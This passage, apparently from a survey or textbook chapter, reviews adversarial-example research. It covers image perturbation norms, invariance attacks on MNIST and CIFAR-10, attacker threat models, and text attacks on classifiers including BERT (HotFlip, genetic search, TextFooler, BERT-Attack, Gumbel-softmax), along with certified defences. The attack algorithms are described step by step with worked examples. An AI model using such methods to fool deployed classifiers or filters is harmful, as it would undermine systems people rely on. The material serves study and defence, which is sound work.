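| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L_∞ adversarial training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 19.4% | 6.0% |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

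Adversarial training within the L_∞ ball hardly helped against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, and the MNIST network trained this way was much easier to fool than the ordinary one. Engstrom and colleagues also searched for damaging angles and shifts by following the gradient of the loss, but the ordinary CIFAR-10 network kept 62.7% accuracy. Ten random guesses made a far stronger attack, because the loss has many low peaks where a gradient search gets stuck.

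Many of these images keep their content but are visibly altered, because a 30° rotation is easy to see. Shifts of up to three pixels, with no rotation, reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 66%.

Engstrom and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image and taking a vote among the network's predictions on several transformed copies of each test image. This raised accuracy against the full search to 98% on MNIST, 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet. But the defender has to know which transformation to train on. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that any single, simply defined type of perturbation is probably insufficient.

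Gilmer and colleagues made the same point with a cruder attack on the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. They changed only background pixels that did not touch the digit, and the network's accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a straight line across the image also fooled the network, after a median of six queries. Enlarging the ball would not solve the problem, because a ball large enough to include the altered backgrounds would also include other digits.

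### Different pictures inside the ball

Sharif and colleagues showed images to 399 people to find out whether small norms guarantee similarity. For each norm, one group saw unaltered images and another saw ordinary adversarial examples. A third group saw images at about the same distance from the originals, but designed to mislead people as well as the network. The table shows how often each group gave the original label.

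| Distance from the original | Unaltered | Designed to fool the network | Designed to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L_0: under 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L_2: 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L_∞: 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The CIFAR-10 distances are 12 times the customary L_2 budget and about three times the L_∞ budget, so we can learn little about those budgets from them. The MNIST result is more damaging, because a member of the team edited the digits by hand and changed only about 35 pixels in each, well within the 112 that Papernot and colleagues had allowed. People in the earlier test could read the digits that one attack produced, but the test did not cover other changes within the budget.

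*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) defines an invariance-based adversarial example as an altered image x′, within ε of the original x, that the network labels the same as x but a person would label differently. The network is wrong about x′ because it ignores a change that should alter its label. Ordinary adversarial examples instead exploit a network's sensitivity to changes that should not affect the label.

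Jacobsen and colleagues illustrated the difference with the two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions described earlier. Their classifier estimates a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates. An attacker can shift some of the length of a point on the outer sphere into the ignored coordinates, so that the point stays on the outer sphere but the classifier assigns it to the inner one. The attacker can also move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing only the ignored coordinates, and the classifier's answer does not change. Testing only one of these attacks would miss the error that the other exposes.

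### Turning a 3 into a 5

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) developed the MNIST version of the attack in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. For each digit, a program slightly rotated, shifted or otherwise transformed training images of other digits and searched for one close to the original. The L_0 attack then copied only the groups of pixels that seemed to matter from that image into the original, while the L_∞ attack changed each pixel's value by at most ε towards its value in that image. The researchers also edited 50 digits by hand.

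Forty people labelled the results. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of those who saw the image agreed on the same new label.

| Attack | Success rate, automated | Success rate, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| L_0 (26 pixels on average when successful) | 55% | not reported |
| L_∞, ε = 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L_∞, ε = 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Even at the customary MNIST budget of 0.3, the label changed for about a fifth of the digits. The argument that rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 restores the original digit is arithmetically correct, but people do not round what they see, and a grey stroke can look like part of a digit. Jacobsen and colleagues describe a network that rounds its input at 0.5. It withstands most L_∞ perturbations below 0.5, but it cannot distinguish a 1 from a 4 if the extra strokes of the 4 are dark enough to round to the background.

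Tramèr and colleagues then asked how often networks agreed with the new labels people had given. The Binary-ABS defence reduces pixels to two values and compares the image with a learned model of each digit.

| Network | L_0 images | L_∞ images, ε = 0.3 | L_∞ images, ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained, L_∞ 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 47% | 0% | 8% |

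The adversarially trained network was designed only for the budget in the middle column, so its other two figures do not count against the claims made for it. But its figure in that column is 0% because it does what it was trained to do, which is to give the same answer throughout the ball.

The same problem affects certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof. One MNIST network provably gives the original label to at least 87% of test digits under any L_∞ perturbation of up to 0.4. On the 100 automated images made within that limit, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the hand-edited images, it matched people's labels only 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it guarantees only that the network's answer will not change, even when the perturbation changes the correct label.

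### Whether one kind of robustness costs the other

Suppose changing 20 pixels turns a particular 3 into a 5, while shifting the same 3 by a small amount changes 60 pixels. With an L_0 budget of 20 or more, a robust network must classify the 5 as a 3. With a smaller budget, training does not cover the shifted 3, and the network may misclassify it. No budget includes the shifted 3 and excludes the 5, because the 5 is closer to the original in L_0 distance.

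This is the core of the trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues describe. The argument shows that robustness within an L_p ball cannot by itself prevent both mistakes. A network could still avoid both if it used a small budget and recognized the shifted 3 for some other reason, such as having seen shifted digits in training.

Experiments by Tramèr and colleagues suggest that the trade-off appears even at moderate budgets. They trained MNIST networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4, and the networks with larger budgets agreed less often with people on the L_∞ invariance examples. A network trained at 0.2 was more vulnerable than an undefended one to label-changing perturbations of 0.3 or more, so its excessive invariance extended beyond the ball used in training. However, the test sets were small, and Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which networks could withstand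 sizeable perturbations. They expect photographs to show the same trade-off once stronger defences exist.

An over-robust network can still score well on ordinary MNIST test digits because they are centred and upright, and few have the strange shapes that an attacker might draw. The number of bright pixels, for instance, should be a poor guide to whether a drawing is an 8, but in MNIST it predicts 8s fairly well and remains predictive under L_∞ perturbations of 0.4. Training on rotated and shifted digits made networks rely less on such shortcuts, but those trained against large perturbations still did worse on invariance examples than an undefended network.

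Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect distance, which would remove the trade-off, would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier. Under such a distance, every image would be closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another. One labelled example per class would then be enough to classify everything, by giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

### Benchmark images that no longer fit their labels

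For photographs, the best evidence at a customary budget comes from a study by Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained CIFAR-10 networks at increasing scale. AutoAttack, limited to 8/255, fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team labelled those images. Their average accuracy across all 10,000 was 90.46%, assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 correctly.

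This figure is close to the limit of about 90% that the team's scaling laws predict for networks. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to many training runs, that estimate how accuracy grows with the size of the network and the amount and quality of data. The agreement suggests that the two limits may have the same cause, but does not show that they do. The formulas also extrapolate a long way. The team estimated that reaching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, while their best network needed a little over 10²¹.

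With the help of labels from GPT-4, the team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class. The rest were too ambiguous to recognize. People also made errors that the attack does not explain. Their accuracy on the 2,629 altered images was 25% lower than on the originals, which implies that they mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals too.

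Invalid images account for a little over a quarter of the network's errors. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed these images, the network's accuracy rose from 73.7% to 79.5%, and estimated human accuracy rose to 96.5%. The budget of 8/255 is therefore somewhat too large, at least for attacks on highly robust networks, but most of the gap between networks and people remains.

### Attackers who do not need to hide

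Even a perfect similarity measure would be of limited use for security if attackers did not need to keep their images similar to anything. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a realistic example of each of their five kinds of attacker.

| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Posting intimate pictures of a particular person despite an automatic filter |
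| Any input that seems genuine | Wearing a disguise that fools a face-recognition camera without alarming the guards |
| Any input with the required content or function | Sending spam or malware |
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (2018) looked for a real product or service where attackers are limited to undetectable changes, but found none. Attackers often benefit from being harder to notice, because they can then deny the attack or keep using it for longer. But if an undetectable change does not work, they can try a more visible one or start from a different image.

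The best-known motivating example was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, since the wind sometimes blows them down.

Other examples had similar problems. A driver who makes a traffic camera misread a licence plate can expect a person to review the photograph when the wrongly fined owner contests the ticket. A retractable cover or a spray that makes the plate unreadable in photographs would defeat human reviewers too.

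Gilmer and colleagues also described a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unaltered images and hopes for a mistake. Adversarially trained networks usually make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do, so they are more vulnerable to this attack.

Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with the others about how much this matters. He argued that security also depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeat and transfer to other models. The fast gradient sign method finds errors in undefended networks very reliably, even though the points it produces fill no volume in the space of images. The right balance depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison reproduced in the paper, a particular robust network was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers using the tested method were present at least 7.1% of the time.

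### What the ball is still good for

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues had argued that a network must be robust within the L_p ball to withstand realistic attackers. The invariance examples show that this argument holds only when the perturbation budget is too small to change an image's correct label. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, a network that agreed with people would fail the standard test on many digits, because the test requires it to keep the original label even when people see a different digit.

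A second defence of the ball treats it as a testbed. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, acknowledged that norms are used for convenience but argued that some are better than others for extending an image's label to nearby images. Leaving out the 1s, he looked for the closest pairs of MNIST images showing different digits. A 7 and a 9 were 3.21 apart in L_2 but 0.996 apart in L_∞. An L_∞ ball of radius 0.3 around the 7 therefore excludes the 9, although it permits noise with an L_2 length of up to 8.4. This supports L_∞ for the digits in the dataset, but Tramèr and colleagues created new images within 0.3 of the originals that showed a different digit.

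A testbed is useful if its lessons carry over to harder problems, and here the training method has carried over better than the trained networks. Engstrom and colleagues improved resistance to rotations using the min-max idea from Mądry and colleagues, but trained on the worst of ten transformations instead of the worst pixel change. Despite their criticisms, Jacobsen and colleagues called L_p robustness "a useful benchmark task".

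The ball can also be useful in research unrelated to security, as Gilmer and colleagues accepted. If a network changes its answer when a person sees no change, it is not recognizing the object as people do, whether or not anyone would exploit the mistake. This argument requires only that the particular altered image keep its label, even if other images in the ball do not.

### Replacing the norm

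The Wasserstein distance, which Wong and colleagues applied to adversarial examples in 2019, measures how much brightness has to move and how far. Moving a single white pixel one place to the right gives a distance of 1, and moving it ten places gives 10, while the L_2 distance is √2 in both cases. An image shifted slightly therefore stays close to the original. The basic definition requires both images to have the same total brightness, so it does not cover simple brightening. Projecting an image back into the ball also requires solving an optimization problem. A small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee that the meaning is unchanged, since moving a little ink a short way can close the gap that distinguishes a 5 from a 6.

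Older formulas for visual similarity have comparable flaws. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns in two images and gives a score of up to 1. Sharif and colleagues found that two portraits that differed by a swapped face scored 0.95, while a portrait and a noisy copy of it scored only 0.87. An image of a horse and a slightly transformed copy scored 0.36.

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used a distance computed by a neural network, called LPIPS. The network processes both images, and the outputs of its layers, suitably rescaled, form a long vector φ(x) for each. The distance is

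d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

In a study on Mechanical Turk, this distance correlated well with how noticeable people found seven kinds of perturbation. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a network on adversarial examples within a limit on d and tested it on ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes. They used L_2, L_∞, spatial, recolouring and JPEG-based attacks, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified it correctly under all five.

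| Training | Accuracy against all five attacks |
|---|---|
| Adversarial training, L_∞ | 0.5% |
| Adversarial training, L_2 | 12.3% |
| Adversarial training, LPIPS | 32.5% |

The third network had not trained on any of the five attacks, so its robustness did generalize, although it still failed on two-thirds of the images. But this method's ball has no simple shape, so finding the best step and projecting back into the ball both require approximations. The limit also depends on a network that may itself miss some changes. Laidlaw and colleagues addressed only changes people cannot see, which leaves out visible stickers that do not alter the object's class.

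Unrestricted adversarial examples, which Brown and colleagues proposed as a challenge in 2018, have no distance limit. Any image counts if people assign it to one class and the classifier assigns it to another. This includes rotations, patches and newly created images, but a program can no longer check whether an attack has succeeded, so people have to label the results. Labelling takes time and money, and people may disagree. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a search that uses human judgements instead of a norm while creating the images, which adds to the labelling work.

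### Robust networks and people on newly made images

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested robust networks on generated images rather than perturbed photographs. They used four ImageNet networks adversarially trained at an L_∞ budget of 4/255. For every possible pair, they adjusted the input of an image generator until one network favoured, say, "lion" and the other "container ship". The generator had learned from ImageNet, so its images contained object-like forms instead of noise.

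This produced 1,008 images. Sixty people chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image. On images designed to make it disagree with another network, each network predicted individual choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. The majority vote of the other people who judged the same image predicted them 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people agreed, the networks' accuracy in predicting their choice stayed near 50%.

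The design partly explains this result. The two networks in a pair always give opposite answers, so each person's choice matches exactly one of them, and the four scores must average about 50%. But the individual scores could have been far from 50%. In simulations where people judged images as one of the networks did, that network scored 85.5% to 87.9%. In the experiment, none of the four networks matched people's choices noticeably better than the others.

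Seventeen other robust networks that were not used to make the images give a fairer estimate of general agreement. They matched people's choices 67.3% of the time on average, with a range of 60.7% to 73.2%. Two people who saw the same image agreed 81.3% of the time on average. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

The search did not keep the images near any photograph, so these results do not show that the networks fail within the L_p ball. A network could have perfect robust accuracy at 4/255 and still classify these images differently from people. Adversarial training directly constrains a network's outputs only near the training images. High robust accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a network divides images into classes as people do.

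Every network in the study was robust, so the results also cannot show whether adversarial training moves networks closer to human judgement or further from it. Reznik and colleagues cite earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which people tended to agree with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one.

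## 2016–2020: searching for adversarial text

Attacks on images and sound combine many changes that are each too small to matter to a person, but text can't be changed in such small steps. A network that processes text first uses a table to convert each word to its embedding, a list of perhaps 300 numbers, and then computes only with those numbers. An attacker can compute a gradient with respect to the embeddings, but a small step along it usually produces numbers that don't match any word, and the nearest real word may be far away and in a different direction.

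Every change that produces text is visible, and a single one can reverse the meaning, as inserting "not" often does. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that replacing every word with a close neighbour produces badly formed sentences that look odd to a reader.

The attacker therefore has to search through combinations of whole substitutions. If each word in a 20-word sentence has 10 possible substitutes, there are 11 options at each position, counting the original word, and 11²⁰, or about 7 × 10²⁰, versions of the sentence. Even if the attacker can change at most four words, about 50 million versions remain. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proved that finding the best version is NP-hard in general, much as Dalvi and colleagues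 had found for spam.

### Any word that points the right way

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. Recurrent networks process a text word by word, updating a running summary as they go. For a chosen word, the team computed the derivative of the network's output with respect to each of the 128 numbers in the word's embedding. The signs of these derivatives show which numbers to raise and which to lower. The attack then replaces the word with the one, from a dictionary of 10,000, whose embedding differs from the original's in the directions that best match those signs. It repeats this with other words until the network's classification changes.

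The attack succeeded on all 2,000 training reviews, changing about 9 of 71 words on average, but it did not check whether each new word fitted the sentence. In the review "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night", it replaced "I" with "Excellent", and the network then classified the review as positive. A person would still read the ungrammatical result as a complaint, so the attack worked much like a spammer's good words.

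### Adding a sentence instead

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of the text without changing the original. They attacked systems that answer a question about a Wikipedia paragraph by picking out a phrase from it. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, one system correctly answered "John Elway". After Jia and Liang added "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV", it answered "Jeff Dean".

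A program wrote these sentences. It altered the question by replacing nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with similar ones. It then chose a fake answer of the same type as the true one and combined it with the altered question into a statement. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the true answer. The attacker tried up to five approved sentences on the system and kept the most damaging.

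Across sixteen systems, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Adding one approved sentence at random, without querying the system, reduced the average to about 47. People's scores fell only from 92.6 to 89.2 in this second test.

A second version of the attack did not require grammatical text. It started with ten random common words. For each position in turn, it tried 20 other common words and every word of the question, then kept whichever word lowered the system's expected score the most. The result was gibberish, but it cut the average score of four systems to 6.7.

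Jia and Liang call the weakness overstability. The systems failed to detect that the added sentence was about a different person and a different game, rather than reacting to a meaningless change as image networks do. The invariance examples on MNIST later exploited the same kind of insensitivity.

### Ranking every swap with one gradient

Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used the gradient to rank real substitutions. Suppose the current word a has embedding e_a and the candidate b has embedding e_b. If the loss were linear, the swap would change it by

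∇L · (e_b − e_a),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, the gradient is (2, −1) and the current word is at (0.5, 0.5). A candidate at (0.9, 0.1) differs from the current word by (0.4, −0.4), so its estimated effect is 2 × 0.4 + (−1) × (−0.4) = +1.2. A candidate at (0.4, 0.9) differs by (−0.1, 0.4), so its estimated effect is −0.2 − 0.4 = −0.6. The attacker chooses the first, because the second should make the classifier more likely to answer correctly.

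One forward and one backward pass through the network give the gradients for every position, so the attacker can score all possible swaps at once. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 has 13,800 possible single-character swaps, and testing each would take a separate query. HotFlip treats an insertion or deletion as a series of swaps, since every later character in the word moves one place.

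Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search to make several changes to a text. The search keeps the ten most promising altered texts, computes new gradients for each, and extends them by one more change. They tested it on a network that reads news items letter by letter and sorts them into four topics (world, sports, business, and science and technology). The items came from AG News, a public collection that many later attacks also used. Changing one letter, from "mood" to "mooP", switched the network's label for an item about Soweto from "world" to "science and technology", with 95% confidence. On average, the attack changed 4.2% of the characters to make the network give a wrong topic with at least 50% confidence. The attack could not turn one vocabulary word into another, which might have changed the meaning.

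A network that reads letters computes an embedding for any string, including misspelled ones, and a typo can put that embedding close to an unrelated word. When one letter of "local" was changed to make "loral", the network's nearest neighbours for the new string included "moral" and "coral". People can usually guess the intended word, and Bouri and Saoud (2025) note in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* that spell checkers can often undo character-level attacks.

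A spell checker does not help against substitutes that are correctly spelled words. Ebrahimi and colleagues also used HotFlip to swap whole words, attacking a network that classifies film reviews. They required the embeddings of the original word and its substitute to have a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The substitute also had to be the same part of speech, and words such as "the" could not be replaced. Under these rules, they could make only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, from 2% of the correctly classified reviews.

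### Breeding altered reviews

Alzantot and colleagues got much further with whole words, and without the network's gradient. They assumed an attacker who can see only the scores for each class. Their basic move makes one substitution:

1. Pick a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
2. Find its eight nearest neighbours in a set of embeddings adjusted to bring synonyms close together.
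3. Keep the four that a language model considers most likely in that place.
4. Insert the one that most increases the score of the wrong class.

The attack applies this move to 60 copies of the review, then breeds them with a genetic algorithm. Copies with a higher score for the wrong class are more likely to become parents. A child takes each word at random from one of its two parents, then receives one more substitution. The attack also keeps the best copy of each generation, and it stops after 20 generations if it has not succeeded.

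In one review, the attack replaced "terrible" with "horrific" or "horrifying", "considered" with "regarded" and "kids" with "youngsters". The network's classification changed from negative to positive, although the new adjectives are at least as harsh. On reviews from IMDB, a film website, the attack succeeded 97% of the time and changed 14.7% of the words on average. Repeating the basic move on a single copy succeeded only 52% of the time and changed 19% of the words.

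### TextFooler: the most important words first

A search that keeps only one copy can do much better if it chooses the order of the words carefully. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced such an attack, called TextFooler. It first deletes each word in turn and measures the importance

I(w) = F_y(x) − F_y(x without w),

where F_y is the network's score for the correct class. If the deletion already changes the answer, the attack adds the rise in the new class's score.

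Suppose a network gives "The plot is dull and slow" a score of 0.95 for negative. The score falls to 0.60 without "dull", to 0.85 without "slow" and to 0.94 without "plot". TextFooler starts with "dull" because removing it lowers the score the most. It collects up to 50 synonyms with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, removes those that are a different part of speech, and tries the rest in the sentence. It discards any new sentence that a separate network rates as too different from the original. If no remaining synonym changes the answer, the attack keeps the one that lowers the score the most, perhaps "muted" at 0.70, and moves on to "slow". If several change the answer, it picks the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original.

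The order in which the words are changed is essential. Jin and colleagues attacked BERT, a network that Google had pre-trained on a large amount of text and that others could train further for their own tasks. Their attack cut BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.2% to 12.5%. Changing the same share of words, chosen at random, cut it only to 80.8%. The single-copy search of Alzantot and colleagues may also have done poorly because it picked words by how many neighbours they had, regardless of their effect on the network.

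### BERT-Attack: substitutes that fit the context

Synonym lists don't account for the sentence around a word, so *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) used BERT to generate substitutes. BERT learns during pre-training to fill in hidden words from their context, so it can rate how well any word fits a given position. The attack first ranks the words by hiding each one from the target network and measuring how far the correct class's score falls. It then runs a separate copy of BERT once on the whole sentence and takes the most likely words at each position as candidates.

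The attack leaves the original word visible at this stage because, if it hid "cat" in "I like the cat", BERT might just as well suggest "dog". Even with the word visible, BERT often rates antonyms as highly as synonyms, since words like "good" and "bad" fit in most of the same places. For reviews, the attack uses a dictionary to filter out antonyms.

Li and colleagues compared the three attacks on BERT networks trained for each task. The table gives the results for AG News, whose items average 43 words. The network classified 94.2% of the unaltered items correctly.

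| Attack | Accuracy after the attack | Words changed | Queries per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search | 51% | 16.9% | 3,495 |
| TextFooler | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 15.4% | 213 |

The genetic search was also slow. On IMDB reviews, it took 2,582 seconds per review, compared with 42 for TextFooler and 16 for BERT-Attack.

These figures compare complete attacks, which differ in more than their search methods. The software library *TextAttack* (2020) divides an attack into four parts: its goal, the substitutions it tries, the constraints on them and the search method. Li and colleagues used the library's version of the genetic attack, which by default considers eight candidates per word and changes at most 20% of the words. TextFooler considers up to 50 candidates and changed 22% of the words on average, more than the genetic attack's limit. TextFooler's better result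 may therefore come from looser limits as well as a better search.

In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) used a genetic search with fewer constraints to reduce BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 84% to 20%. BAE, another attack that takes its substitutes from BERT, reduced it to 36%. But the genetic attack changed 21% of the words, compared with 14% for BAE, and did not require the new text to be similar to the old. On AG News, it left BERT with 73% accuracy, far above the 10.6% that Li and colleagues reported for their own attack. Figures from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the constraints match.

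### Why a greedy search can be enough

TextFooler and BERT-Attack are both greedy. They settle one word at a time and never go back, though the best combination might require a different first choice. Lei and colleagues identified a condition under which this loses little. Let f(S) be the highest score for the wrong class that the attacker can reach by changing only words in the set S. The function is submodular if

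f(A ∪ {i}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {i}) − f(B)

whenever B contains every word in A. In other words, changing word i never helps more after other words have changed than it did before. For example, replacing "slow" might add 0.20 to the wrong class's score in the original review but only 0.15 once "dull" has gone.

If f is submodular, a classic theorem guarantees that greedily adding the most useful word achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible gain. The guarantee fails if two words affect the answer only when both change. Neither looks useful alone, so a greedy search may miss both.

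Lei and colleagues proved that f is submodular for two simplified kinds of network. The first is a convolutional network with non-overlapping windows and no negative weights in its last layer, and the proof covers only substitutions that raise the output of every filter. The second is a recurrent network whose running summary is a single number, with further conditions on its weights and activation function. The recurrent network in their own experiments had a summary of 512 numbers. Practical attacks also fix each substitute when they choose it, whereas f(S) is defined by the best combination of substitutes for the whole set. The theorem therefore makes the success of greedy search plausible but does not guarantee it for BERT. Even where the guarantee applies, 63% of the possible gain may not be enough to change the classifier's answer.

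The team also compared the search methods, giving each the same candidate words. The table shows their success rates against a convolutional network when the attacker could change up to 20% of the words.

| Dataset | Gradient estimate alone | Greedy search with queries | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake news | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Email spam | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp reviews | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

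The gradient estimate alone, a linear approximation like HotFlip's, did poorly. Lei and colleagues explain that it describes the loss only very close to the original embedding, while the embeddings of two synonyms can be far apart. Their combined method uses the gradient only to choose which words to change. It picks the five words with the largest gradients, then queries the network to find the best combination of substitutes. This took about a quarter as long as the greedy search.

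The comparison somewhat favours the combined method because the team left a little random noise switched on in the network, and noise obscures the effect of one substitution more than the effect of five.

Paraphrasing whole sentences made the attacks even stronger. On Yelp reviews, attacks that changed 10% of the words succeeded about 5% of the time. When the attacker first paraphrased up to 60% of the sentences, they succeeded almost 60% of the time.

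### Mixing words to make the search continuous

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, replaced the choice of a word with a set of probabilities. For every position i, their attack stores one adjustable number for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary, and softmax turns these numbers into probabilities π_i. The network then receives the average embedding

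e(π_i) = Σ_j π_ij e(j).

If the attacker assigns probability 0.75 to a word with embedding (0.9, 0.1) and 0.25 to one with embedding (0.5, 0.5), the network receives their weighted average, (0.8, 0.2). No word has this embedding, but the attacker can follow the gradient to adjust the probabilities gradually at all positions at once.

The difficulty is to get back to real words. An even mixture of many words might fool the network although none of them would do so alone. The attack therefore uses the Gumbel-softmax, which adds random noise before the softmax and divides by a temperature. At a low temperature, each random draw puts nearly all the weight on one word, so the network sees something close to real text. The attack minimizes

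E[ℓ + λ₁ · NLL + λ₂ · (1 − similarity)]

over these draws. The loss ℓ falls to zero when a wrong class leads by a chosen margin, as in Carlini and Wagner's attack. NLL is high when a language model finds the text unlikely, and the last term is high when the text differs in meaning from the original, as measured by another network's embeddings.

Projected gradient descent on an image produces a valid image wherever it stops in the ball. In Guo and colleagues' text attack, the attacker has to draw words from the final probabilities, check whether the network misclassifies them, and draw again if it doesn't. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy on AG News to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% under BERT-Attack, but it required access to the network's weights.

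An attacker can use the same probabilities to generate many different texts and try them on another network, needing only the labels it returns. This helps because a single altered text often doesn't fool a second network. Jin and colleagues altered IMDB reviews to fool BERT, but two other networks still classified about 85% of them correctly.

*Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) applies the Gumbel-softmax to misspellings. BERT and similar networks split some words into fragments, so the attack searches for replacement fragments, with penalties that keep the new word close to the original in appearance and length.

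### Bounding every allowed substitution

Adversarial training gave uneven protection. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their letter-reading network on new HotFlip examples at every step, and the attack's success rate fell from 98% to 69%. Alzantot and colleagues added a fixed set of 1,000 altered reviews to the training data. The network learned to classify nearly all of them correctly but was no more robust to new attacks. Jin and colleagues also added a fixed set of examples, and BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews rose only from 11.5% to 18.7%. Making new examples throughout training, as Mądry and colleagues did for images, is slow when each one takes hundreds of queries.

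A certified defence instead tries to prove that no permitted combination changes the answer. If every word has a fixed list of substitutes, the set S(x) from the general attack problem is exactly defined and finite, but far too large to check one version at a time. In 2019, two teams, one including Jia and Liang and the other led by Huang, avoided checking each version by using interval bound propagation. The method draws a box around the embeddings of a word and all its substitutes. It then calculates the lowest and highest values that each number in the next layer could take, and continues through the network. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no combination of substitutes can change the answer.

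The box also contains points that are not words, so the method can fail to certify a robust network. The three words from the HotFlip example, for instance, are at (0.5, 0.5), (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.9). No substitution among them would change the answer of a classifier that keeps its answer as long as the two numbers add up to more than 0.8, because the sums are 1.0, 1.0 and 1.3. But the smallest box around the words runs from 0.4 to 0.9 in the first coordinate and from 0.1 to 0.9 in the second. It includes (0.4, 0.1), whose sum is 0.5, so the certificate fails. Training can reduce this problem by minimizing the worst loss that the bounds allow. Bouri and Saoud still describe the method as computationally intensive and overly conservative.

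Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of the text and picks the most common class, without calculating bounds inside the network. If that class wins by a large enough margin, a statistical argument shows that no permitted substitution could change the result.

Bouri and Saoud bound the network's sensitivity to changes in its input. For each output i and input j, they calculate an upper bound M_ij on the absolute value of the derivative. A perturbation δ can then change output i by at most Σ_j M_ij |δ_j|, and training reduces the M values along with the ordinary loss. They report 84.3% certified accuracy on IMDB, about 16.7% more than with interval bound propagation.

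All these guarantees depend on the list of substitutes. Bouri and Saoud point out that most certified defences assume access to the attacker's synonyms, while a real attacker can use any word. The list may also contain words that change the sentence's meaning. A certified network then has to give the wrong answer, as on MNIST, because its prediction can't change with the meaning.

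## 2018–2026: whether altered text keeps its meaning

TextFooler, one of the attacks described above, changed "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's answer changed from positive to negative, so the attack counted as a success. But a person might also call the new review negative, in which case the review's meaning had changed and the classifier was right about the new text. The example comes from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), the first of several audits of how often this happens.

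### Measures that stand in for the ball

Text attacks have no L_p ball, so they replace the budget ε with a threshold on an automatic measure of similarity. Each measure allows some changes that it should exclude.

Edit distance counts the letters or words that an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. Replacing one letter turns "the hotel is now clean" into "the hotel is not clean".

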